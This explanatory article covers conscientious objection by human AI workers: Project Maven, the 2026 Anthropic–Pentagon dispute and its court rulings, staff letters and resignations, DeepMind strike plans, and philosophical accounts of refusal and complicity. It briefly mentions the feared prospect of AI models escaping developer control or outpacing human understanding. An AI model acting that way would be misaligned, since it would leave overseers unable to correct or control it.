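# Conscientious objection by AI researchers and engineers

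## AI companies, their decisions and the staff who refused

Conscientious objection is a person's refusal, on moral grounds, to do or continue work that an employer or state expects. A familiar example is a conscript who refuses to fight. In the AI industry, objectors are researchers and engineers who refuse to help build, train or release a system because they think it is unjust or too dangerous. A few have resigned, and many more have signed letters asking their company as a whole to refuse such work.

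Most of the cases come from a few developers, meaning companies that train an AI model and decide on its release and customers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. All three sell to the public, businesses and governments, and have signed contracts with the US military.

### Where staff take part, and who decides

A model passes through several stages before it reaches users, and an employee can be given a task they object to at any of them. Practice varies between companies, but the work is usually divided as follows.

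| Stage | What staff do | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Devise model designs and training methods | Research managers, within a computing budget that executives set |
| Data | Collect, filter and label text, images and code | Team leads and lawyers |
| Training | Run the computation that produces the model, then tune its behaviour | Senior executives, because a large run ties up much of the company's hardware |
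| Safety testing | Probe the model for dangerous abilities and failures | Safety teams choose the tests; executives decide what result is good enough |
| Release | Prepare the product and its safeguards | The chief executive and a few others, sometimes on the advice of an internal committee |
| Adaptation for a customer | Tune a special version, change its filters, give technical support | Executives, sales staff and lawyers, in negotiation with the customer |

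How much staff know about a model's use depends on the stage at which they work. Someone who improves a training method contributes to every later model but can seldom name a customer. Someone who adapts a model for an army knows the customer but may never learn what the army does with it. The company may not know either. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplied national-security agencies with a separate version of its model, Claude Gov, under looser usage rules than those for the public. After delivery, it could neither alter the model nor see what officials typed into it. The remaining restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

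Staff have no vote at any of these stages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let an internal Safety Advisory Group make recommendations but left the decision to the company's leadership. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, including for refusing an assignment. Few technology workers belong to a union, although staff at Google DeepMind in London have begun to unionise. Staff do have leverage because their skills are scarce. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of staff campaigns to a shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of AI specialists. This leverage is informal and uneven. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has much more of it than a contractor who labels data by the hour.

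### An unjust use, or a danger in the system itself

One of the two main grounds on which staff object is unjust use. The system works as intended, but someone does wrong with it, for example by letting it choose whom to kill or using it to monitor a whole population. The evidence for such an objection comes from contracts, the customer's record and the law. A binding limit on use could in principle remove the objection.

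The other ground for objection is a danger in the system itself. Objectors fear that the model will fail badly or escape its developer's control, even when everyone who uses it means well. Their evidence comes from tests and from arguments about systems that do not exist yet. No clause in a sales contract can address this fear. Objections to a use tend to arise when a company adapts a model for a customer, whereas objections to the system extend to the earlier work of research and training. A refusal can rest on both grounds, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

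### Wiener, Rotblat and Parnas

Scientists had refused on each of these grounds long before there was an AI industry. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on the control of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, Wiener declined, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947. He argued that handing over scientific information is not always an innocent act, and he resolved to publish nothing more that might do harm in the hands of militarists. He conceded that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal to send it was a formal protest.

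Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he left Los Alamos by the end of the year. He left because his reason for doing the work no longer applied, not because his view of the weapon had changed. Most of his colleagues knew much the same but stayed.

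David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, did not object to military work. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, but resigned within weeks on technical grounds. He argued that nobody could test the software under real conditions before the first attack, so there would never be good reason to trust it, and that a government that trusted it anyway might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Parnas published his full reasoning, which let other specialists check it. Wiener and Rotblat had based their refusals on judgements about people and states, which are harder for colleagues to verify.

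### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

The first large refusal inside an AI company began at Google in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage to identify vehicles, people and other objects that analysts had previously searched for by eye. Google supplied tools and engineering help. Most of its staff learned of this only when the press reported it that March. Google said the software flagged images for human review and served non-offensive purposes. Critics on its staff replied that the same images could guide a strike.

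In April employees sent an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Belfield counts 3,000 signatures that month; the total later reached about 4,000. In May the technology site Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over the contract. Some of them also objected that Google's leaders had become less open with staff about such decisions.

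Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, but it did not cancel the work under way. The same month it published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. These limits were narrower than the letter's demand, since Pichai said at the same time that Google would keep working with the military in fields such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October the company dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the new principles.

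In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledges, Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it had said it would not pursue. The new text commits the company to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any specific application. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Staff who had joined Google or stayed there because of the 2018 list could not hold the company to it, because Google had made the promise to the public at large and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

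### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

The next dispute was between Anthropic and the US government. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that a machine carries out without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

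In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put such terms into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he objected to the use itself, arguing that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect too little. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude could not yet do the task reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This second objection is much closer to Parnas's, and better testing or a better model could eventually remove it.

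The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces operate. Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiation, later added that Anthropic had wanted officials to telephone for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception. Depending on a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation is a real problem for an army, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic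 had sought any control beyond its usage policy and this offer of exceptions.

Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Its published wording allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law and established safety protocols. But the company also named three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It relied on running the model in its own cloud, with its own filters and staff involvement, to enforce them.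 OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not carry the designation. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's design addresses a weakness in Anthropic's, which depended on the customer keeping its word, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how well the filters work.

### The staff letters and Google's agreement

Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. According to The Decoder, more than 100 people who worked on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune reported nearly 900 on 10 March. Some employees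 of the two companies also filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

Google had meanwhile been negotiating an agreement for classified work. On 27 April more than 560 of its employees asked Pichai to refuse all such work. They included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, the model could be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without anyone at Google finding out. A written limit would not have met that objection, because staff could not tell whether the customer was complying with it.

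Google signed the same afternoon, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported the wording, which Reuters could not verify. According to that report, which Reuters summarized in Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The parties also agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and should not be used for these purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control".

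The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) said the contract had no carve-outs of the kind Anthropic wanted. If The Information reported the text accurately, that is a slight overstatement, but the clause is weak. It records what the parties intend, and its last words appear to permit even surveillance and target selection if a human oversees them. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google responded that it remained committed to the principle in the clause and that providing access on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Google's duty to adjust filters may matter most to staff, because one of its engineers will have to carry it out.

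### How the dispute stands

Anthropic has won one lawsuit and lost another. The government had made the designation under two statutes, and the challenge to each went to a different court. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The court noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier.

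On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute before the California court refers to an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not need proof of bad intent. The dissenting judge would have required it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. On that reading, the US Constitution gives developers much more protection when they criticise the government's terms than when they refuse them.

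Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the court decides, the California injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own contracts.

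## What counts as conscientious objection

Conscientious objection extends beyond military conscription. Many countries let doctors decline certain procedures, as Baecker points out in *Conscientious objector tech workers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* applies the term to anyone who will not follow a rule or legal order because they personally oppose it. Its examples include officials who refuse to issue same-sex marriage licences and parents who refuse to vaccinate their children. Few readers will sympathise with both, but calling a refusal conscientious does not imply that the person was right.

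At an AI company, a person's refusal to do work is a conscientious objection when someone expects that particular person to do the work, the reason for refusing is moral, and the aim is not private gain.

### Testing the definition

Wiener's 1947 letter does not meet the condition about expectation, because he was turning down a request from a stranger, an aircraft researcher with no authority over him. A graduate who will not apply to an AI company is in a similar position. The Never Again pledge, which Baecker describes, is a closer case. After the election of Donald Trump, almost 3,000 technology workers promised not to help build databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. They refused in advance, and a signatory would become an objector only if given such work. Rotblat meets the condition, because he was expected to continue work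 he had already begun on the Manhattan Project.

Engineers who threaten to resign but keep working have pressured their employer without yet refusing any work. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, several Google engineers confronted Urs Hölzle, a senior technical executive, over allegations that the company had helped. They threatened to resign, and he said he supported them, according to a former executive cited in Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

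The moral reason for an objection can be hard to separate from other reasons. Parnas's case against missile-defence software was technical, but he resigned because a government that trusted the software might endanger people. A contractor who stops labelling violent images because they give him nightmares has a good reason, but it concerns his own health. If he stops because he believes the labels will train a weapon, he is a conscientious objector. He may well have both reasons, and then whether he counts as one depends on whether the moral reason would have been enough by itself.

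People can meet the condition about private gain even if they have a personal stake in what they refuse. Rosa Parks, who broke a segregation law on an Alabama bus, belonged to the group whose rights she was defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a conscientious act must be sincere and serious but need not be selfless. An engineer who refuses to build software for monitoring office staff can be an objector even if the software would monitor her too. A researcher who raises ethical doubts during a pay negotiation and drops them after getting a rise is not an objector. Someone who resigns on principle and joins a rival at a higher salary may be sincere, but outsiders can't point to a personal sacrifice, which is one of the usual signs of sincerity.

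### How objection differs from other kinds of dissent

| Practice | What the employee does | What happens to the disputed work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious objection | Declines the work openly, on moral grounds | The employee does none of it |
| Civil disobedience | Breaks a law in public to press for a change of law or policy | It may continue |
| Whistleblowing | Discloses suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it | The employee may go on doing it |
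| Petitioning | Asks the company or the government to change course | The employee usually goes on doing it |
| Striking | Withholds labour together with others until the employer makes concessions | It stops for a time, often along with work that nobody objects to |
| Resigning | Leaves the job, for any reason | The employee does none of it, and nothing else for the company either |
| Covert non-performance | Pretends to do the work, or does it badly on purpose | It slows or fails, and managers do not know why |

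A person can combine conscientious objection with other forms of protest, such as whistleblowing. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts. She believed the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Google says nobody should use its models for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which she said bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Her resignation was a conscientious objection. Publishing the agreement was a separate act, closer to whistleblowing, and whistleblower laws mainly concern disclosures of that kind.

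Civil disobedience requires breaking the law, and most refusals in AI companies break no law. An American engineer who turns down an assignment risks dismissal, not prosecution. In April 2024, however, police arrested nine Google employees at sit-ins in the company's New York and Sunnyvale offices. The employees were protesting against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Philosophers call this indirect civil disobedience, because the protesters broke trespass law to draw attention to the contract, not to oppose the law itself.

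Covert non-performance may have the same moral motive as open refusal, but an engineer who quietly mislabels data gives managers no chance to answer the objection or reassign the task. Users may also rely on a system without knowing that one of its builders has weakened it.

### Rawls's contrast

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, drew the best-known distinction between civil disobedience and what he called conscientious refusal. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. Conscientious refusal means not complying with "a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". An assignment from a private employer is neither of these, so the distinction applies to AI companies only by analogy, but it separates motives that are easy to confuse.

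People who commit civil disobedience appeal to a conception of justice that they share with the majority, but someone who conscientiously refuses need not do so. Rawls's example is the early Christians, who would not perform the religious acts that the Roman state prescribed. Their reasons were religious, and they did not expect pagans to accept those reasons. Similarly, a pacifist engineer can decline to work on targeting software without assuming that her colleagues are pacifists. Refusal can also rest on shared political principles, as when someone refuses to obey a law that would require them to take part in enslaving another person.

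A refusal also does not have to aim at changing policy. Rawls describes refusers as people who "bide their time" and hope they will never have to disobey. They may think the majority will not listen, or they may have no time to make their case.

Finally, refusal need not wait until other means have failed. For Rawls, civil disobedience is normally justified only as a last resort, among other conditions. But a soldier ordered to do something inherently evil does not have to obey while he appeals to a higher authority, because he would have done the wrong before the answer came. An engineer told to remove a model's safeguards by Friday is in much the same position if what she fears is as grave. An engineer starting a two-year project has time to argue first, although she may not have to.

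Rawls rejects the idea that the law must always respect conscience, and mentions human sacrifice as a religious practice that a state may forbid however sincere the believers are.

He also admits that in practice there is "no sharp distinction" between the two kinds of dissent, and that one act can have strong elements of both. Henry David Thoreau, whom Rawls lists among the refusers, withheld his poll tax over slavery and the war against Mexico and was jailed for it in 1846. He then gave a public lecture urging his neighbours to do the same. The philosopher Emanuela Ceva goes further and treats conscientious objection as a form of political participation. The philosopher Candice Delmas observes that when many people refuse at once, the effect can be close to that of a protest. Both points matter in a company where word of a refusal travels quickly.

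### Does a private refusal show less conviction?

Many liberal philosophers hold that private objectors, who want only to be excused, have a stronger claim to protection than protesters who want to change the rules for everyone. Kimberley Brownlee challenges that view in *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (2012). She argues that people who truly believe something is wrong are willing to say so and defend the belief. Open protesters show this willingness, whereas people who stay silent cast doubt on their own sincerity.

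Lim (2021), in *Differentiating Disobedients*, sets out the four conditions that Brownlee attaches to conscientious conviction:

- Consistency: the person's judgements, motives and conduct agree, as far as the person can manage.
- Universality: the person thinks the act is wrong for anyone in similar circumstances, not just for themselves.
- Non-evasion: the person accepts the risks of living by the belief. Rawls expected lawbreakers to accept punishment, but Brownlee requires only that they accept the risk of it.
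- Dialogue: the person is willing to give reasons to others and to consider that they may be mistaken.

An engineer who is told to work on a surveillance product might ask for a transfer "for family reasons". She avoids the argument and the risk that would come with objecting openly, but her colleagues learn nothing about her view of the product. On Brownlee's account, they have reason to doubt that she holds any conviction about it.

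Critics have replied with counterexamples. Christopher Cowley describes a committed vegetarian who does not accept that she could be wrong about eating meat, and compares her to Rosa Parks, who was just as sure that segregation was wrong. Neither is open to correction, yet hardly anyone would deny that both have conscientious convictions. Delmas adds the case of someone who opposes abortion on grounds of conscience but will not judge women who have one, and so fails the universality condition.

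The best reply to Brownlee builds on Lim's distinction between having a conviction and showing it to others. Lim is concerned with lawbreakers who want the public to tell them apart from ordinary criminals, and leaves open whether a person must meet Brownlee's conditions to have a conviction. Lim treats the conditions as typical signs of conviction, which observers should weigh against the rest of a person's conduct. On this view, an employee's silence leaves others with less evidence of her conviction, but does not prove that she has none. She may be silent because she has a family to support or has signed an agreement like the one Liguori made public. Brownlee herself accepts that vulnerability and the burden of speaking can outweigh the reasons to speak.

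The audience also matters. An engineer who tells her manager that she will not do a task, explains why and accepts the consequences has met Brownlee's conditions in front of the person who gave the order. She has not told the newspapers, but her refusal was not addressed to the public. Publicity is also an uncertain sign of sincerity, since a well-known resignation can bring attention and job offers that a quiet refusal does not. Brownlee's argument is therefore strong against covert non-performance and false excuses, but much weaker against an objector who is open with the employer and silent in public.

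### Forms of refusal in AI work

The narrowest form of objection is to decline a single task, such as adapting a model for one customer, and continue with all other work. The employer loses very little if a colleague is willing to take over. The objector also remains on staff and can be asked again.

A transfer deals with that problem by moving the employee away from a whole stream of work. But a manager can turn down the request, and the employee must then either do the work or refuse it outright. Transfers that managers grant seldom become public, so nobody outside the companies can say how common they are.

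Only the few people whose approval a release needs can withhold a safety sign-off. Doing so is often just part of the job, as when a tester refuses to approve a model that has failed its tests. She becomes an objector if the model has passed every test on the company's list and her managers expect her signature, but she withholds it because she believes the tests miss a serious danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related category, "rule departure", in which officials deliberately do not carry out a duty of their office for reasons of conscience, which sometimes serves the purpose of the office better. The tester's refusal may not stop the release. Where safety staff only advise, as under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, executives can go ahead without her approval.

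In a research strike, staff hold back the work that would do most to improve the company's main products. Resignation goes furthest, since it ends all of a person's contributions, including any work they thought valuable, as well as their say inside the company. In the Never Again signatories' list of responses, resignation comes last, after raising the issue with management, protesting and whistleblowing. How serious a wrong must be to justify each form is a separate question.

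### Four cases

#### The air-gap engineers

Early in 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from all others on a network. The feature is not dangerous in itself, and banks may want it too, but Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. The engineers did not think the company should help the government wage war. They became known inside Google as the Group of Nine.

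Bloomberg News based its account on four current and former employees, who would not name the engineers. One person familiar with the matter said that Hölzle had postponed the feature, and another said that the group had succeeded in getting its scope reduced. Google declined to comment, and it was unclear whether the company had dropped the feature or still meant to build it over the engineers' objections. The work was not especially difficult, so Google could easily have found others to do it.

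If the account is accurate, this case has all four parts of a conscientious objection. The engineers' superiors expected the work and knew they had refused it, and the reason was moral. No report suggests that the engineers stood to gain. Collective Action in Tech, an archive of campaigns by technology workers, lists the episode as a protest, which is also fair, because nine people acted together and other staff took up their cause. But the engineers withheld only the work they objected to, whereas strikers usually withhold other work as well to increase the pressure.

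#### Jack Poulson

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google, worked on the accuracy of its search results. In August 2018 he learned from the press that the company was secretly developing Dragonfly, a search app for China that would remove material on subjects such as democracy and peaceful protest. He argued with his managers, decided in mid-August that he could not stay, and left on 31 August. In his resignation letter, which The Intercept (2018) published, he said he had to go "to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protection for dissidents". He believed about five people had resigned over the project.

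Poulson later called himself a conscientious objector in the title of a New York Times article, *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*. Baecker asks whether the description is fair. The doubt is whether Google expected him to do the work he objected to, because nobody had assigned him to Dragonfly. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it, and he was not one of them. But part of his job was to improve the handling of searches from different countries, and Google could have built that work into the Chinese product without telling him. Poulson counts as an objector because Google expected him to go on with his ordinary research, and he refused over where it might end up.

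Poulson was also a protester. Some colleagues urged him to wait because Google might still abandon the plan, but he answered that resigning before the decision gave him some chance of influencing it. He also appealed to Google's public promise, in its AI Principles, not to build technology whose purpose contravenes human rights. In Rawls's terms, he had the aims of civil disobedience, although he broke no law. Google did not respond to The Intercept, but Poulson said executives told staff that a prototype that could let the Chinese government trace searches to phone numbers was within existing norms, since governments often make law-enforcement demands. He said they also asked where the demonstrable harm was.

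In *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action*, Poulson (2019) credits the air-gap engineers' refusal with inspiring later protests at Google, including the campaign against Project Maven. The engineers stayed at the company, but Poulson thought that a serious ethical disagreement obliges an employee to resign.

#### The research strike at DeepMind

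In May 2026, as staff at Google DeepMind in London sought union recognition, they and colleagues elsewhere were considering research strikes. In these strikes, staff would abstain from work they expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The demands included an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google DeepMind replied that it valued constructive dialogue with employees, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Liguori, who had taken part in the union effort, told Steinhorn for an article of 1 December that she was not saying a strike was close.

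The plan, as staff describe it, is mainly a strike. A researcher who improves Gemini's mathematics would stop work to win a concession about military customers, and would presumably resume once Google agreed. For some participants it could also be conscientious objection. Google supplies Gemini to the Pentagon, so a researcher might believe that any large improvement to the model helps the military, and refuse to work on it for that reason even with no hope of changing Google's policy.

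Openness also matters. Autokaam's *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch* says that strikers would avoid detection by continuing to work on less significant updates. If this unconfirmed claim is right, the action would be covert non-performance, which Rawls calls conscientious evasion. It would also work poorly as a strike, because managers cannot give in to pressure they have not noticed.

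#### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow this process deliberately, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed. Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the text. One count, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the signatories at nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, about 3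 percent of OpenAI's and about 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

The statement is a petition. The signatories withheld no work, and their employers could endorse it without changing anything they were doing. Signing carried some risk, or at least some people thought it did. In a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

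Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the statement, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, and argued that everyone must slow down together because nobody will stop alone. Someone who believes this can sign to warn of the danger and still go on building AI without contradicting themselves, provided they are right that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

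## Responsibility for a system one helped to build

People who refuse work at an AI company often say that doing it would make them complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The familiar cases involve a helper close to the crime, such as the lookout at a burglary. AI staff are usually much further away. Hundreds of colleagues helped build the model they work on, and customers use it for purposes that most of the staff never hear about.

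### Taking part in a joint project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz introduces the problem in *Complicity* (2000) with a bank robbery. Two partners plan it. One recruits a driver, who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other partner buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked his police record but did not. A guard dies in the raid. A prosecutor will say "they" killed him, and Kutz asks whether "they" includes the driver and the dealer.

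Two common-sense principles would limit who is responsible for a harm. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, calls them "individual difference" and "individual control": people are responsible only for harm that their own acts made a difference to, and only for what they could control. Both principles work badly for large organisations. Kutz's example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he regards as inhumane and militarily worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned anyway if any one of them had stayed at home. Under the principle of individual difference, no ordinary crew member is therefore responsible for the bombing.

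Kutz's alternative, the Complicity Principle, begins: "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in the wrong". The principle also covers harm that others cause. He adds that people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". The test is whether a person means to do their part in something a group does together, even if they do not want the result. A navigator who hates the raid but guides the bomber to the city is still doing his part. By this test the driver shares responsibility for the robbery, although he was wrong about the target. The dealer does not, because he was careless but was not taking part in a robbery.

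The legal philosopher John Gardner, who debated complicity with Kutz in 2005, holds that accomplices do make a difference, by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. Suppose an engineer spends a year on targeting software, and the army discards it and buys a rival product. On Kutz's account, she arguably shares responsibility for the strikes that followed because she took part in the project, while Gardner would not count her as an accomplice to them. Gardner's view is more convincing here, because although she may deserve criticism for what she was willing to do, it is hard to see why she should answer for deaths in which her code played no part.

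### Responsibility as a matter of degree

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), do require a causal contribution. They treat responsibility for it as something that varies with four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is for contributing, which depends on whether she acted freely and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was helping and that the thing was wrong
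- how much she contributed
- how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, sharing the wrongdoers' purpose makes complicity worse but is not necessary for it. A supplier who cares only about the money can be complicit in a massacre. Someone who contributed little is less to blame but still complicit. Kutz also allows that participants may deserve different responses, but his account, unlike Lepora and Goodin's, requires that someone first count as a participant.

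### Four people at one developer

Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model to an army. The army uses it to choose targets and kills many civilians in strikes that the laws of war forbid. Four of the developer's employees wonder how responsible they are.

| What the employee does | Does she take part in the joint project? (Kutz) | How do the factors fall? (Lepora and Goodin) |
|---|---|---|
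| Adapts the model for targeting | Yes | A large and specific contribution, made with knowledge of the purpose |
| Trains the general model | Yes, if the project is supplying the army; no, if it is building a model | A large contribution to every use; she may know the customer but not the use |
| Runs the safety tests | She takes part in the release | Her work helps the release go ahead but may prevent deaths |
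| Works on a photo-storage app | No | A very small contribution, through revenue and reputation |

The two accounts agree about the engineer who adapts the model. Her best defence is that she agreed to help the army find lawful targets and it did something else. That defence is good if she had no reason to expect what happened, but poor if she knew how often the model made mistakes or knew that officers would have no time to catch them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says it is "almost impossible" for a person to review hundreds of AI-selected targets properly in a short time, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. An engineer who has heard that warning cannot easily claim to be surprised when officers miss the model's mistakes.

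The accounts differ on the responsibility of the person who trains the general model. Her team's contribution may be larger than anyone's, since without it there would be nothing to adapt. But whether she participates, in Kutz's sense, depends on how one describes the project. She would say she is building a model that can reason well, and that what the sales department does with it is separate. Levine notes that Kutz's account runs into difficulties in cases like this, where it is unclear whether someone is an intentional participant.

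Now suppose the developer signs the army contract halfway through her project, and she hears about it. Her work and intentions stay the same, but her responsibility seems to change, because she now knows where her improvements are going. Lepora and Goodin can explain this change, which intention alone cannot, since knowledge is part of their second factor. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, also starts from Kutz's principle and argues for expanding it.

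The safety tester's responsibility is harder to judge. If her tests stop the model from mistaking a school for a barracks, she has made the wrong less serious. But executives rely on her results when they decide to release the model, and a reassuring report may persuade a hesitant customer. She is most clearly at fault if she reports that the system is reliable when she knows it is not, because others will then act on a false belief she gave them. If she reports honestly and her managers ignore her, she bears much less of the responsibility.

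Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 after more than two years of working on AI safety there, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the classified agreement with the Pentagon, and that when it did, he could not remain "in good conscience". In an essay for Transformer, an AI newsletter, he acknowledged that some staff feel they should stay to steer the company. That is a serious reason for a tester in particular, since her replacement may be less careful, but it is weaker if nobody acts on the tester's findings.

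On either account, the photo engineer bears little responsibility, but people in her position have still resigned. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on the security of the Android phone system, left in June 2026 and told colleagues that the decision had become "unavoidable". *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that Google's agreement with the Pentagon was one of his reasons. Someone can decide not to belong to an organisation, or not to take its money, even if they did not help with what they object to.

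### When the same work serves good and bad uses

Most work on a general-purpose model is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, a researcher who makes a model better at reading images helps both radiologists and air forces.

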